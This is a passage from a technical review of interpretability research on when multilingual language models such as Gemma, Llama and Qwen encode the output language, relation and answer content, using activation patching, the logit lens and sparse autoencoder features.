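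This explanation is untested, and the researchers don't claim to know whether mT5 represents relation and language separately. Its few mixed answers show the opposite pattern from those in the decoder-only models. In all ten languages, mT5 gave the English answer to the receiving prompt's question more often than it gave the source prompt's answer in the receiving language. The language may arrive slightly earlier than the relation in mT5, or this pattern may be another sign that mT5 defaults to English.

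### Two meanings of "content"

In fact recall, the relation, such as "capital of", arrives before the language, and the answer, such as Paris, arrives after it. The answer is the counterpart of the concept the model has to express in translation, such as BOOK, which also arrives after the language.

In translation, the counterpart of the relation is the operation "translate". Dumas and colleagues could not have detected when this operation appears in the model, because both of their prompts ask for a translation, so patching the operation from one prompt into the other would not change the answer. The two studies are therefore compatible with a single order, in which the relation or operation comes first, then the output language, and then the specific answer.

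This reading explains why both studies failed to find one combination, the source concept in the receiving prompt's language. In the translation sweep, patches at the last position never produced it (书, "book" in Chinese). In fact recall, the equivalent answer, "París", was very rare when the prompts had the same relation. If the two tasks had opposite orders for language and answer, this combination should have been common in one of them.

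The distinction between a relation and its answer also holds within a single language. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched last-position states between English prompts in four decoder-only models. The prompts asked for facts, plurals, past tenses or opposites. A transfer's onset was the first of two consecutive tested layers at which it succeeded more than 40% of the time. In Llama 3 8B, the relation began to transfer at layer 10 and the answer at layer 20. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers. A stricter threshold of 50% reduced the gap to as few as 4 layers in the smallest Llama model but did not reverse the order.

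In one control, the source prompt asked for the language of Japan and the receiving prompt for the capital of France. At the best middle layer, 79–86% of patches produced "French", which is the source prompt's relation applied to the receiving prompt's subject, and at most 11% produced "Japanese". When Agarwal patched early layers at the subject's own position, the subject transferred 90–100% of the time, compared with about 2% at the last position. As in translation, the information exists early at one position and reaches the last position later, so the late arrival of the answer does not mean that the model is slow to process the subject.

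### What would refute this reading

The two orders come from different models as well as different tasks. Dumas and colleagues found their order mainly in Llama 2, while the fact-recall researchers did not test any Llama model. The prompts also specify the output language differently. A translation prompt has labels and worked examples, whereas a Spanish question implies that the answer should be in Spanish. Running both tasks in EuroLLM would show whether the model or the prompt format matters.

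The random-word control from the translation experiments also complicates this order, because patching in its states before layer 12 did no harm. If "translate" had reached the last position well before the output language, those patches should have removed it. Either the operation and the output language arrive together in Llama 2, or later layers can copy the operation to that position again.

A direct test would vary the operation, the language and the word in one pair of prompts. The source prompt could ask for the opposite of "small" in Italian, and the receiving prompt for a synonym of "hot" in Chinese. If the operation arrives first, then the language, then the answer, patches at successive layers should produce, in order, a Chinese synonym for "hot", the Chinese word for "cold", "freddo" (Italian for "cold") and "grande" (Italian for "big"). An Italian synonym for "hot" would show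 that the language had arrived before the operation, and the Chinese word for "big" that the answer had arrived before the language.

Some logit-lens studies seem to refute the second half of the order. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel et al., 2025) compared last-position states for questions in different languages. In Llama 2, states for different relations began to diverge around layer 9, and states for different answers to the same relation around layer 12. States for the same fact in two languages stayed similar until layer 28, where the logit lens also began to favour the answer in the question's language over its English equivalent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation first, then the answer, and then the language. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) found a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 3B. For Japanese questions that the model answered correctly,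 the English answer ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

These results show when the answer becomes readable as a word in the output language, whereas the patches test whether the state already contains information that will determine the language. A state can decode to "Buddhism" and still contain an instruction to write Japanese. The similarity scores between languages, which peaked at around 0.8, are consistent with this. If each state is the sum of a common part and a language part, and all these parts are perpendicular, a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a language part half as long as the common part.

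Lu and colleagues also found that the state at layer 21 affects more than the English answer decoded from it. At that layer, they added the average difference between states from translation prompts and states from fact prompts. Among cases where the model had already formed the right English answer, this raised the share it finished correctly in the question's language from 40% to 68%.

Still, one could dismiss any contrary evidence by appealing to an instruction that the lens cannot detect, so the claim needs a patching test. One could insert the layer-21 state from a Japanese question about Thailand's main religion into a Spanish question about another country's main religion. If the model answered "budismo", the state would have contained the answer without the language, and the proposed order would be wrong for that model. If it answered in Japanese, the state must already have contained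 the language while the lens showed English.

### Pulling word order apart from language

At least one feature of the output language, its word order, seems to be in place while the lens still decodes English words. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse translate phrases such as "the red apple" between German and French. The middle layers decode to "apple" when the output is French, which puts the noun first, and to "red" when it is German, which puts the adjective first.

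The patches between prompts for "green car" in French and "red chair" in Dutch test this causally. Word order, language and content can combine in eight ways, each with its own next word:

| Language and content | Noun first, as in French | Adjective first, as in Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French, green car | voiture | verte |
| French, red chair | chaise | rouge |
| Dutch, green car | auto | groene |
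| Dutch, red chair | stoel | rode |

The researchers used 197 noun phrases in 90 combinations of languages. They built similar tests for verb-object order, which differs between English and Japanese, and for the position of modal verbs, since Turkish puts "has to" after "sleep". The next table shows the largest average rise in probability for each of three outcomes, with the patched layer that produced it in brackets.

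| Construction and model | Order only | Order and language | Order, language and content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noun phrase, mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| Noun phrase, Aya Expanse | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| Noun phrase, Llama 3 | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| Verb and object, mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| Verb and object, Aya Expanse | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
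| Verb and object, Llama 3 | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
| Modal verb, mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |
| Modal verb, Aya Expanse | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
| Modal verb, Llama 3 | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |

In eight of the nine rows, syntax peaks first, then language, then content. The exception is verb and object in Llama 3, where syntax and language peak at the same layer. Two of the eight are mGPT results in which the effect on syntax alone rounds to zero, so they provide almost no support for this sequence. The rows also give only the layer where each peak occurs, which may be well after the rise begins. For example, content that peaks at layer 31 may have been rising in probability for many layers.

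The noun-phrase test has a more specific weakness. The output language was always noun-first in the receiving prompt and adjective-first in the source prompt. English also puts the adjective first, so a patch that merely weakened the noun-first order might make the model default to English order. Results from the other constructions make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patches from Turkish into languages that put the modal verb first raised the probability of the Turkish order alone by 0.12 in Aya and 0.10 in Llama 3, although English has the opposite order. In the reverse direction, the effect was zero in both models.

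Word order separates from language most clearly in Llama 3. In Aya, order and language switch together at layer 15 on the same French and Dutch prompts, and "verte" rises but never becomes the top answer. mGPT has almost no stage in which only the order has changed, and its middle layers show no sign of English. It is the only one of the three models known to have had balanced training data, but it is also by far the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, so either its data or its size could explain the difference.

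Word order may appear in earlier layers because it affects what the model has to retrieve. To translate the next word, the model must first determine whether that word is the noun or the adjective. Word order would then act like the relation in fact recall, since both determine which item later layers look up. On this view, the syntax–language–content sequence is another case of the same general order.

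To check that the order signal is independent of language, the researchers replaced the output of the attention head most sensitive to word order in each model with that head's average for a different output language. Replacing French with Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, changed little. Replacing French with German shifted probability between noun and adjective without favouring German words. The effect was small, as expected from changing a single head, and weaker in Aya. It disappeared in both Aya and Llama 3 when German was the language of the receiving prompt.

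The head's average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different orders. At least for this head, French and Vietnamese outputs are largely interchangeable but not identical.

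## Matched and mismatched patches: an early pull to English and a late choice of language

The fact-recall experiments left open whether a patch from an English prompt transfers a request for English or lets the model default to it. Qian and Scherrer argue that the model defaults to English. In three models, they found that an English signal appears at the last position in the middle layers, followed one layer later by the content of the answer. The requested language appears only in the later layers. Their main evidence comes from whole-sentence translation, where they compare patches that contain the right sentence with patches that do not.

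### One sentence in two directions of translation

Gemma 3 4B may translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. Qian and Scherrer looked for such cases in FLORES+, a collection of 1,012 text segments, mostly single sentences, with translations in many languages. They scored Gemma's translations with xCOMET-XL, a learned measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, and kept sentence $i$ if

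$$q_{\text{weak}}(i) < \tau_{\text{weak}} \quad\text{and}\quad q_{\text{strong}}(i) \ge \tau_{\text{strong}},$$

where $q$ is the score in each direction and the thresholds $\tau$ differ by at least 0.10. For Kashmiri and Hindi into English, the thresholds were 0.50 and 0.90, which left 550 sentences. Other pairs of directions had their own thresholds, and each had to supply at least 50 sentences. Where FLORES+ gave too few, the researchers added news sentences from a second collection.

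The source prompt uses the strong direction and the receiving prompt uses the weak one. Each prompt has five example translations, then the sentence to translate, then the name of the output language and a colon. The patch replaces the state at that colon after one layer, only while the model generates the first token of its translation. The model generates the rest without further patching, although later tokens can still attend to the patched position.

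The 22 pairs of directions fall into three groups:

| What differs | Pairs | Example of a weak direction | Example of a strong direction | What a patch can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input language only | 7 | Kashmiri to English | Hindi to English | Content |
| Output language only | 9 | English to Nynorsk | English to Swedish | Output language |
| Both languages | 6 | Kashmiri to Chinese | Hindi to English | Both |

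Nynorsk is one of the two written standards of Norwegian. When both directions have the same output language, a better translation after the patch can't come from a change of output language. When only the output language differs, both prompts contain the same sentence in the same language, so the source prompt doesn't contain a better version of it. Pairs in which both languages differ need a further comparison to separate the two effects.

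### Four patches that share an instruction but not a sentence

To separate the sentence's content from whatever all successful translations in one direction have in common, Qian and Scherrer compared four patches:

| Patch | What happens to the state at the last position | Sentences behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | The strong-direction state replaces it | The same sentence |
| Mismatched | A strong-direction state replaces it | A different sentence |
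| Mean | The strong-direction average, rescaled to normal length, replaces it | All the sentences |
| Difference | The strong average minus the weak average is added to it | All the sentences |

To see what the comparison can reveal, suppose that the strong-direction state for sentence $i$ is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the sentence:

$$h_i = g_{\text{strong}} + s_i.$$

The general part includes the output language and the instruction to translate. The matched patch supplies $g_{\text{strong}} + s_i$, the mismatched patch supplies $g_{\text{strong}} + s_k$ for another sentence $k$, and the mean supplies little besides $g_{\text{strong}}$. The difference patch keeps the receiving state's own content and adds $g_{\text{strong}} - g_{\text{weak}}$.

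If the later layers use only the general part, all four patches should have the same effect. Once they also use the sentence-specific part, the matched patch should do best, and the mismatched patch should do worse than the mean because it supplies the wrong sentence. If the patches have the same effect at some layer, the state there may still contain content, but that content makes no difference to the output.

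### English at layer 16, content at layer 17

In six pairs, the source prompt asks for English and the receiving prompt asks for another language. Together they contain 980 sentences. The table shows how much each patch raised the overlap with the correct English translation, in chrF++ points:

| Patch | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Mismatched | 7.8 | 28.5 |
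| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, no patch raised the score by as much as 2 points. The jump at layer 16 reflects the model switching language, with 68–94% of the outputs in English, depending on the pair. A patch from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence because the model still took the content from the receiving prompt. The difference patch also worked, which shows that one direction, the same for every sentence, is enough to cause the switch.

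The patches diverged at layer 17, where the matched patch raised the score by 36.1 points and the mismatched patch by 31.8. The seven pairs with the same output language give a cleaner test of content, because no switch of language can affect the score. Over 1,403 sentences, the matched patch at layer 17 raised the score by 1.79 points, while the mean lowered it by 0.34 and the mismatched patch by 2.35, which is the order that the sum predicts. One layer earlier, the matched and mismatched patches were less than half a point apart.

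An improvement of 1.79 points is small. Qian and Scherrer point out that the unpatched translation was already in the right language, so only its content could improve. The design also limits the gain, because a patch that acts only on the first token can give the model a better start but cannot correct each later word.

A further experiment supports layer 17 as the start of content transfer. Using a sparse autoencoder, Qian and Scherrer divided the features active in each source state into those common to at least 90% of the sentences and those specific to a few. They then subtracted the specific features from the matched patch. This raised the score by 4.60 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features gave a lower score at every layer they report, so the effect depends on which features they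 removed.

### The jump in reading comprehension

The same layer stands out in Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with parallel versions in many languages. Qian and Scherrer chose 943 cases in which Gemma answered a question wrongly in one language and correctly in another, and patched from the correct run into the wrong one. With the matched patch, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. The mismatched and mean patches levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about the rate for guessing among four options. Guessing still improves on the unpatched accuracy of 0.10, which is low because the researchers selected questions that the model got wrong.

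They cite this task as further evidence that the English default comes before content. But the model answers with the letter A, B, C or D, which is the same in every language, so the test shows when the answer becomes transferable, not whether the model switched to English earlier. "Content" may also be too strong a word, since the patch may carry either an understanding of the passage or only the letter that the source run has already chosen.

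### Other output languages switch late and seldom

When the source prompt asked for a language other than English, most switches began at layers 22–24, and fewer outputs changed. The table gives the largest share of outputs that a matched patch moved into the source prompt's language:

| Language the receiving prompt asks for | Language the source prompt asks for | Share switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
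| Khmer | Chinese | 0.44 |
| Khmer | Hindi | 0.42 |
| Nynorsk | Swedish | 0.12 |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 0.08 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model "resolves" the specific output language in these later layers, and that closely related languages are the hardest to exchange. They put the switch at layer 24 for both pairs of related languages. They looked for letters that only one of the two languages uses, such as Norwegian "ø" and Swedish "ö", and took the median layer over the outputs that switched. The shares in the table correspond to only about 18 switched outputs out of 148 for Nynorsk and Swedish and 12 out of 151 for Ukrainian and Russian, so the figure of 24 describes a small minority of sentences.

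Kashmiri is an exception to the late switch. Gemma translates into it very badly, and when the receiving prompt asked for Kashmiri, all four patches changed the language at layer 17, whether the source prompt asked for Hindi, Russian or Ukrainian. Qian and Scherrer suggest that almost any other language can override the model's weak tendency to write Kashmiri. The layer at which a switch appears may therefore depend on how strongly the model tends to write the language the receiving prompt asks for, as well as on when the new language becomes available.

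### The same order in Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows of the table show by how many chrF++ points the matched patch outscored the mismatched one. The first of these rows covers pairs that switch to English, and the second covers pairs with the same output language.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
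| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Start of content transfer | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Switch between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus mismatched at the switch to English | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus mismatched at the start of content transfer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The order is the same in all three models, but the separation is less clear in Llama. There, the effect of the English patches grew gradually over layers 10–13, and the right sentence already made a statistically significant difference at layer 13, though it was only 1.6% of the total effect at that layer, compared with 13% one layer later. A one-layer gap between gradual changes is weak evidence for two distinct stages.

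The late switch in Llama also rests on less data. Only 46 sentences for Nynorsk and Swedish and 45 for Ukrainian and Russian passed the selection. If about a tenth of them switched, as in Gemma, about nine outputs determine the layer where the switch happens.

### Is the early English signal a default or a request?

In all six pairs behind the early switch, the source prompt has five examples of English output and ends with the label "English", so its last-position state may simply encode the prompt's request for English. The mean and mismatched patches would carry the same request. The agreement among the four patches therefore shows that the signal does not depend on the sentence, but the signal could still come from that request rather than from a default to English.

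The patches change the output, so by layer 16 a state from a prompt that asks for English must already differ from one that asks for Chinese. This rules out the simplest kind of default, in which every run holds the same English signal at layer 16, whatever language the prompt asks for. Copying such a signal from one run to another would change nothing, and it would cancel out of the difference between the averages.

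As with the function-vector patches, the source state might supply a request for English, or the patch might only erase the request for Chinese. Unlike the first explanation, the second requires that the model default to English when no language is requested.

Other experiments do show that English is a fallback. When Lasnier and colleagues removed language heads from a larger Gemma model, it could still write English but not keep to other languages. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found the principal component that best separated English from Chinese sentences at each layer of Qwen3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then removed that direction from each state while the model responded to Chinese prompts. At the final layer, this reduced the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18% in Qwen and from 93% to 26% in Llama, and the models mostly wrote English. Removing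 the direction from Qwen's early and middle layers had no such effect.

Srivastav's intervention doesn't target English, so it is better evidence for a default to English than a patch from an English prompt. The test is imperfect because removing the direction sets the state's position along it to the average over English and Chinese sentences, which does not leave the state without a language. Llama's late layers also reacted to random changes of the same size. Still, Qwen was easier to steer from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese, which fits a bias towards English.

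A model can fall back on English without passing through English on its way to another language. Qian and Scherrer's evidence for such an intermediate stage comes from the logit lens. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk without a patch, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. This looks like a temporary English stage before the Nynorsk output. However, the source sentence was itself in English, and logit lens readings are only correlational.

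Some evidence suggests that a patch can carry a request for a particular language. In one of the 22 pairs, the source prompt asks for German and the receiving prompt asks for Chinese. Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as English and other high-resource languages in Latin script, which apparently includes this pair. German is very unlikely to be Gemma's default when the prompt asks for Chinese, so an early switch into German would mean that the patch had carried the request for it. Qian and Scherrer extend the idea of a default to "high-resource Latin" languages, but a default that covers both English and German would not explain why a source prompt asking for German leads to German rather than English.

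Patching can also transfer a request for a language other than English before it transfers content. Patches switched the output to Dutch in *Separating Syntax from Language* and to Italian in the original translation sweep, and an early switch that worked only for English could not produce either result.

A better test would patch from a prompt that doesn't specify an output language. If that patch at layer 16 turned a Chinese translation into an English one, the model would have fallen back on English without being instructed to use it. Patching from prompts that specify Indonesian would test the opposite explanation, since an immediate switch to Indonesian would show that the patched state carries an instruction about the output language. For now, the patches show that English is unusually easy to impose in the middle layers, and the removal experiments show that it is a fallback, but neither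 shows that Gemma chooses English at layer 16 and replaces it later.

### What the late switches measure

Replacing the layer 24 state at the last position produces Swedish for at most about one sentence in eight. If layer 24 settled the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish at that position, the patch should usually produce Swedish. The low rate may be partly due to how Qian and Scherrer apply the patch.

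If a patch replaces the last position's state after the final layer, the first token generated is the one the source prompt would have produced. A patch in the last few layers has nearly the same effect, so after a matched patch from an English-to-Swedish prompt, the translation should normally begin with the first token of the Swedish version. If the finished sentence is still in Nynorsk, either the model must have returned to Nynorsk after that token or the token must be the same in both languages. Many Nynorsk and Swedish sentences begin with "Det", and both Ukrainian and Russian sentences can begin with "В".

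After the first token, the model computes a new last-position state without a patch. The label "Nynorsk" and the five Nynorsk examples are still in the prompt, and the model can attend to them for every word. The share of outputs that switch language therefore depends on how far one token can override the rest of the prompt. A Chinese character clearly marks a switch away from Khmer, but "Det" could begin a sentence in either Nynorsk or Swedish. This could explain much of why more distant languages switch more often.

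A sentence that begins in English tends to continue in English, even when the prompt asks for Chinese. At layer 32 of Gemma, only one layer remains to process the patched state, so the patch has little influence beyond the first token. Yet the mean patch at that layer raised the overlap with the English translation by 36.3 points. This persistence is consistent with a bias towards English, but it also means that the difference between English and Swedish may not arise at the patched layer.

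The information about Nynorsk must remain available at positions outside the patch. Qian and Scherrer also patched the positions of the sentence to be translated, in pairs with the same input language, and found no change in the probability of the reference translation. The information is therefore most likely at the positions of the label and the five examples. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that their results concern only the last position, and that other positions may carry a signal that their patches do not move.

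Attention heads may explain the figure of 24. In the same Gemma model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the two heads most important for writing French in translations from English were in layers 17 and 24. If the head in layer 24 also reads the request for Nynorsk from the label or examples, it would restore Nynorsk after a patch at any earlier layer, while a patch after layer 24 would overwrite the head's output. On this account, the request is present elsewhere in the prompt well before layer 24, and the head copies it to the last position again.

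Two changes to the experiment would separate these possibilities. The first is to repeat the patch for every new token, as Feucht and colleagues did when they patched concept induction heads. If Swedish then became common, the late states would contain the choice of language, and the single patch would have been too brief. The second is to supply the first token of the Swedish translation without a patch. If as many sentences continued in Swedish as after a late patch, the patch would have contributed nothing beyond that token.

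### A direction that works and features that do not

The difference patch moves Gemma's output into English with a single direction, so one might expect a few sparse autoencoder features to do the same. To find out how well features describe that direction $r$, Qian and Scherrer computed

$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta}\lVert r - X_k\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

where the columns of $X_k$ are the directions of the $k$ highest-ranked features. A value of 1 means that some combination of the features reproduces $r$ exactly. For the switch to English with 50 features, the value was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore describe the direction worst at the layers where it begins to change the output. Using 100 features raised the value at layer 15 only to 0.54.

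The researchers then tried to cause the switch by intervening on features. They checked by hand which features corresponded to each output language, which left three to seven per layer. They then removed the features for the receiving prompt's language, added those for English, or did both. The three comparison patches (matched, mean and difference) put 76–97% of outputs into English. The feature interventions left 0–5% in English, the same as with no intervention, even at four times the normal strength.

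The failure is unlikely to come from a poor autoencoder, since Gemma's autoencoder reproduced the states with a relative error of only 4–10%. The same test failed in Qwen, but the error was 27–55%, which makes the result hard to interpret. In Llama, the error was so large that Qian and Scherrer did not run the test.

English may be a difficult language to capture in features. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for features that were active in every sample of a language but not in every sequence of random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, it typically found fewer than five per language. Removing the top two Portuguese or German features made text in that language harder for the model to predict and hardly affected other languages. Removing the English features had almost no effect, even on English text. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of English is entangled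 with general concepts and spread over many features. This would explain why a direction towards English can work when a handful of English features does not.

Features do work for other languages. Wong and colleagues used vectors built from them to steer Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 3 models, including the 4B model, into twelve non-English languages. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed one feature in one layer of Gemma 2 9B while it continued English text. With the best feature and layer for each target language, the output was in that language 98% of the time for Chinese, 94% for Japanese, 89% for Spanish and 85% for French. Their prompts did not ask for any particular language, so the feature had less to override than in Qian and Scherrer's translations, where a label and five examples specified the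 output language.

For related languages, by contrast, Qian and Scherrer found that fifty features accounted for 0.91–0.95 of the direction between Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian, at layers 24–25, but no feature intervention changed the language. They conclude that whether features can represent a distinction is independent of whether that distinction has a causal effect at the last position.

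The English result supports this conclusion better than the Swedish one does. At those layers, copying the whole state switched only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without a patch. The Swedish features therefore had almost no effect to reproduce, and their failure is weak evidence about whether Gemma uses them. Changing them at every position of the prompt, as Chou and colleagues' formula does, would be a fairer test.

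## What it means for a layer to settle the output language

Qian and Scherrer place Gemma's choice between Nynorsk and Swedish at layer 24 of 34. Dumas and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 has computed the output language by layer 12 of 32, while logit-lens studies of Llama 2 find words in that language only in the last few layers. These experiments detect different events, although all the studies describe the model as resolving or deciding a language.

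A request for Italian is *available* once patching the hidden state at the last position into another prompt can make the model write Italian there. The output language is *fixed* once changes elsewhere in the prompt, such as a different language label, no longer affect it. It is *readable* once the logit lens decodes the hidden state as Italian words.

Overwriting the last position cannot directly show that the language is fixed, because this patch changes the next token even after the final layer. A direct test would leave the last position alone and change the states at the label and the worked examples. Dumas and colleagues did a similar test for the concept by patching the word to be translated, and the patch stopped working after layer 15. None of these studies has done this test for the language.

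### One request for Russian in Gemma

Qian and Scherrer applied the logit lens to the same prompts they used for patching, so we can compare the two methods within one model using their results for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows their results for a request for Russian.

| Event | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | Copy the last-position state into a prompt that asks for another language only weakly, and find the first layer where the answer switches | Layer 17, in a prompt that asks for Kashmiri |
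| Fixed | Change the label and examples from layer $j$ onwards, and find the first $j$ where the language no longer changes | No direct test; a copied state overrides a request for Khmer only from layers 22–24 |
| Readable | Add up the probabilities that the lens gives to Cyrillic tokens, and find where the sum passes one half | After layer 24 |

The Cyrillic probability stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, reached 0.38 at layer 24 and ended at 0.97. The lens therefore showed almost no sign of Russian at layer 17, although a state from that layer could already turn a Kashmiri translation into Cyrillic text. If the patch had only erased the request for Kashmiri, a model that defaults to English should have written English. However, the researchers located the switch by counting Cyrillic letters, so the state might have contained something less specific than Russian.

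The difference between Kashmiri and Khmer comes from the receiving prompt. Suppose that attention heads bring the request to the last position between layers $a$ and $b$. A patch after layer $j$ then has one of three effects:

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{no switch} & j < a\\
\text{the copied request competes with the prompt's own} & a \le j < b\\
\text{only the copied request remains} & j \ge b
\end{cases}
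$$

The answer should switch near $a$ when the competitor is weak, as Kashmiri is, and nearer $b$ when it is stronger. Qian and Scherrer's late switches may therefore show when Gemma stops reading the Khmer label, not when it first represents Russian. The comparison is imperfect because the Russian source prompts translated from German in the Khmer test and from English in the Kashmiri test.

What counts as *readable* also depends on how finely one distinguishes languages. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the lens gave tokens in Latin script a probability of about 0.50 up to layer 15, 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. Many of those tokens were English words, however, and the letters that distinguish Nynorsk from Swedish became more likely only from layer 24, so dating the choice of language to layer 17 by script alone would be too early. A language can therefore be readable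 for several layers without being the one the model writes.

In a test in *Separating Syntax from Language*, an instruction changed what the model was about to output while the intermediate layers still decoded to English. The researchers patched activations in Llama 3 8B from a prompt with French output into one with German output, then applied the logit lens to the layers after the patch. A patch at layer 14 made the English noun more prominent in those layers, as French word order requires, and the German noun began to compete with the German adjective in the answer. The test covered word order and one pair of output languages, but the same method would work for the output language itself.

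### LinguaMap's curves for the whole answer

Patching studies usually look at the first token or intervene only there. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues decoded every token of the answer at every layer in *LINGUAMAP* (2026). They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. One version of the prompt was entirely in the question's language, and the other had English instructions to reason and answer in the question's language.

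They joined the decoded tokens into words and ran a language identifier on each word. The score for language $\ell$ at layer $l$ is the average over the $M$ words,

$$P^{(l)}(\ell) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{(l)}(\ell),$$

where $p_j^{(l)}(\ell)$ is the probability that word $j$ belongs to that language.

In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, English dominated from the start. The language of the question began to recover only after layer 55, and then only partly. With English instructions, it did not recover at all. English was even more dominant in the smaller Qwen3-8B, where only French recovered, also partly, after layer 25.

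BLOOM-7.1B, which has 30 layers, never favoured English when the whole prompt was in another language. Scores for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were between 0.4 and 1 up to layer 10, fell in the middle layers and recovered after layer 20, while the English score stayed below 0.1. With English instructions, the scores for the question's language fell below 0.2, then partly recovered for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish.

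BLOOM's high early scores may have little to do with choosing a language. When a model is writing in Arabic, its latest token is usually Arabic, and an early hidden state may still resemble that token. The language identifier also has to assign a language to everything the lens produces, including fragments that belong to no particular language. The late recovery is easier to interpret because the words decoded from late layers are close to the model's output.

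Tamo and colleagues also averaged each prompt's hidden states and compared English prompts with their translations. In BLOOM, the cosine similarity was 0.97–0.99 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi in the last few. In Qwen3-32B, it was near 0.99 for Spanish and French between layers 6 and 55, 0.95–0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. The similarity fell only slightly after layer 55.

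The paper infers three phases from these curves, in which early layers bring the languages into a shared space, middle layers work on the task, and late layers produce the output language. The curves support the convergence and the later separation but do not test whether the middle layers do the reasoning. High similarity is also hard to interpret without a comparison to unrelated prompts, since averages over long prompts with the same format may be similar whatever the questions are about.

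### Training only the last layers

If the last layers control the output language, training them alone should correct a model that answers in the wrong one. Tamo and colleagues used 2,500 examples to train Qwen3-32B and BLOOM, keeping a fifth for validation. The examples came from five business subjects in MMLU and combined English instructions with questions and worked reasoning in the five other languages.

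They compared training all layers, only the last ones, or a random subset. For BLOOM, they trained the last layer. For Qwen, their paper gives both two and three layers as the best choice. They trained 1.5 billion of Qwen's 32 billion parameters (about 5%) and 0.5 billion of BLOOM's 7.1 billion (about 7%). BLOOM's share is higher than the 3–5% they state for both models.

Language consistency is the percentage of answers mainly in the intended language, whether or not they are correct. The table gives this percentage for prompts with English instructions and shows the task score in brackets. The MMLU questions came from subjects outside business, MGSM contains school mathematics problems, and XQuAD requires the model to find answers in a passage.

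| Model and test | Before training | All layers | Last layers | Random layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 8.4 (60.5) | 99.9 (78.8) | 99.6 (74.4) | 98.3 (1.7) |
| Qwen3-32B, MGSM | 6.8 (57.0) | 95.0 (87.0) | 98.6 (84.6) | 53.8 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-32B, XQuAD | 11.0 (52.7) | 100 (51.9) | 100 (53.5) | 97.9 (1.1) |
| BLOOM-7.1B, MMLU | 29.5 (22.3) | 99.9 (33.7) | 98.7 (21.1) | 55.6 (0.0) |
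| BLOOM-7.1B, MGSM | 18.4 (0.4) | 100 (2.2) | 99.6 (2.0) | 68.0 (0.0) |
| BLOOM-7.1B, XQuAD | 71.2 (6.6) | 99.9 (21.0) | 99.8 (21.0) | 43.1 (0.0) |

Changing the last layers was therefore enough to correct the language of almost every answer, including answers to kinds of questions absent from the training data. The last layers can use only what earlier layers pass to them, so they must have received the information that a question was in Hindi, either at the last position or through attention to the question. Because the earlier layers stayed frozen, that information was also available before training, even though Qwen mostly answered in English then.

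The experiment does not show that only the last layers can control the language. With random layers trained, Qwen still used the intended language for about 98% of its answers on two of the three tests. But this training also ruined both models' ability to do the tasks, which makes them a poor comparison. A better comparison would train a block of early or middle layers gently enough to preserve the task scores.

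After training, Tamo and colleagues repeated the lens and similarity measurements. Similarity in the middle layers was unchanged, which they cite as evidence that the intervention left the model's shared representations intact. But this result was guaranteed, because those layers were frozen and always compute the same states from the same prompt. The lens curves could change slightly in those layers because the model was now writing different answers. Neither measurement gives much evidence about where the output language was settled before training.

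The last layers may also have learned partly to avoid English, which was not among the training languages. When Tamo and colleagues trained Qwen's last three layers for five passes through the data, the model answered only 29.8% of English questions in English. The figure was 8.7% with five layers and 98.1% with two, so the problem is avoidable. But a high score on non-English questions does not by itself show that a model follows the language of the question.

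### Neurons between the request and the words

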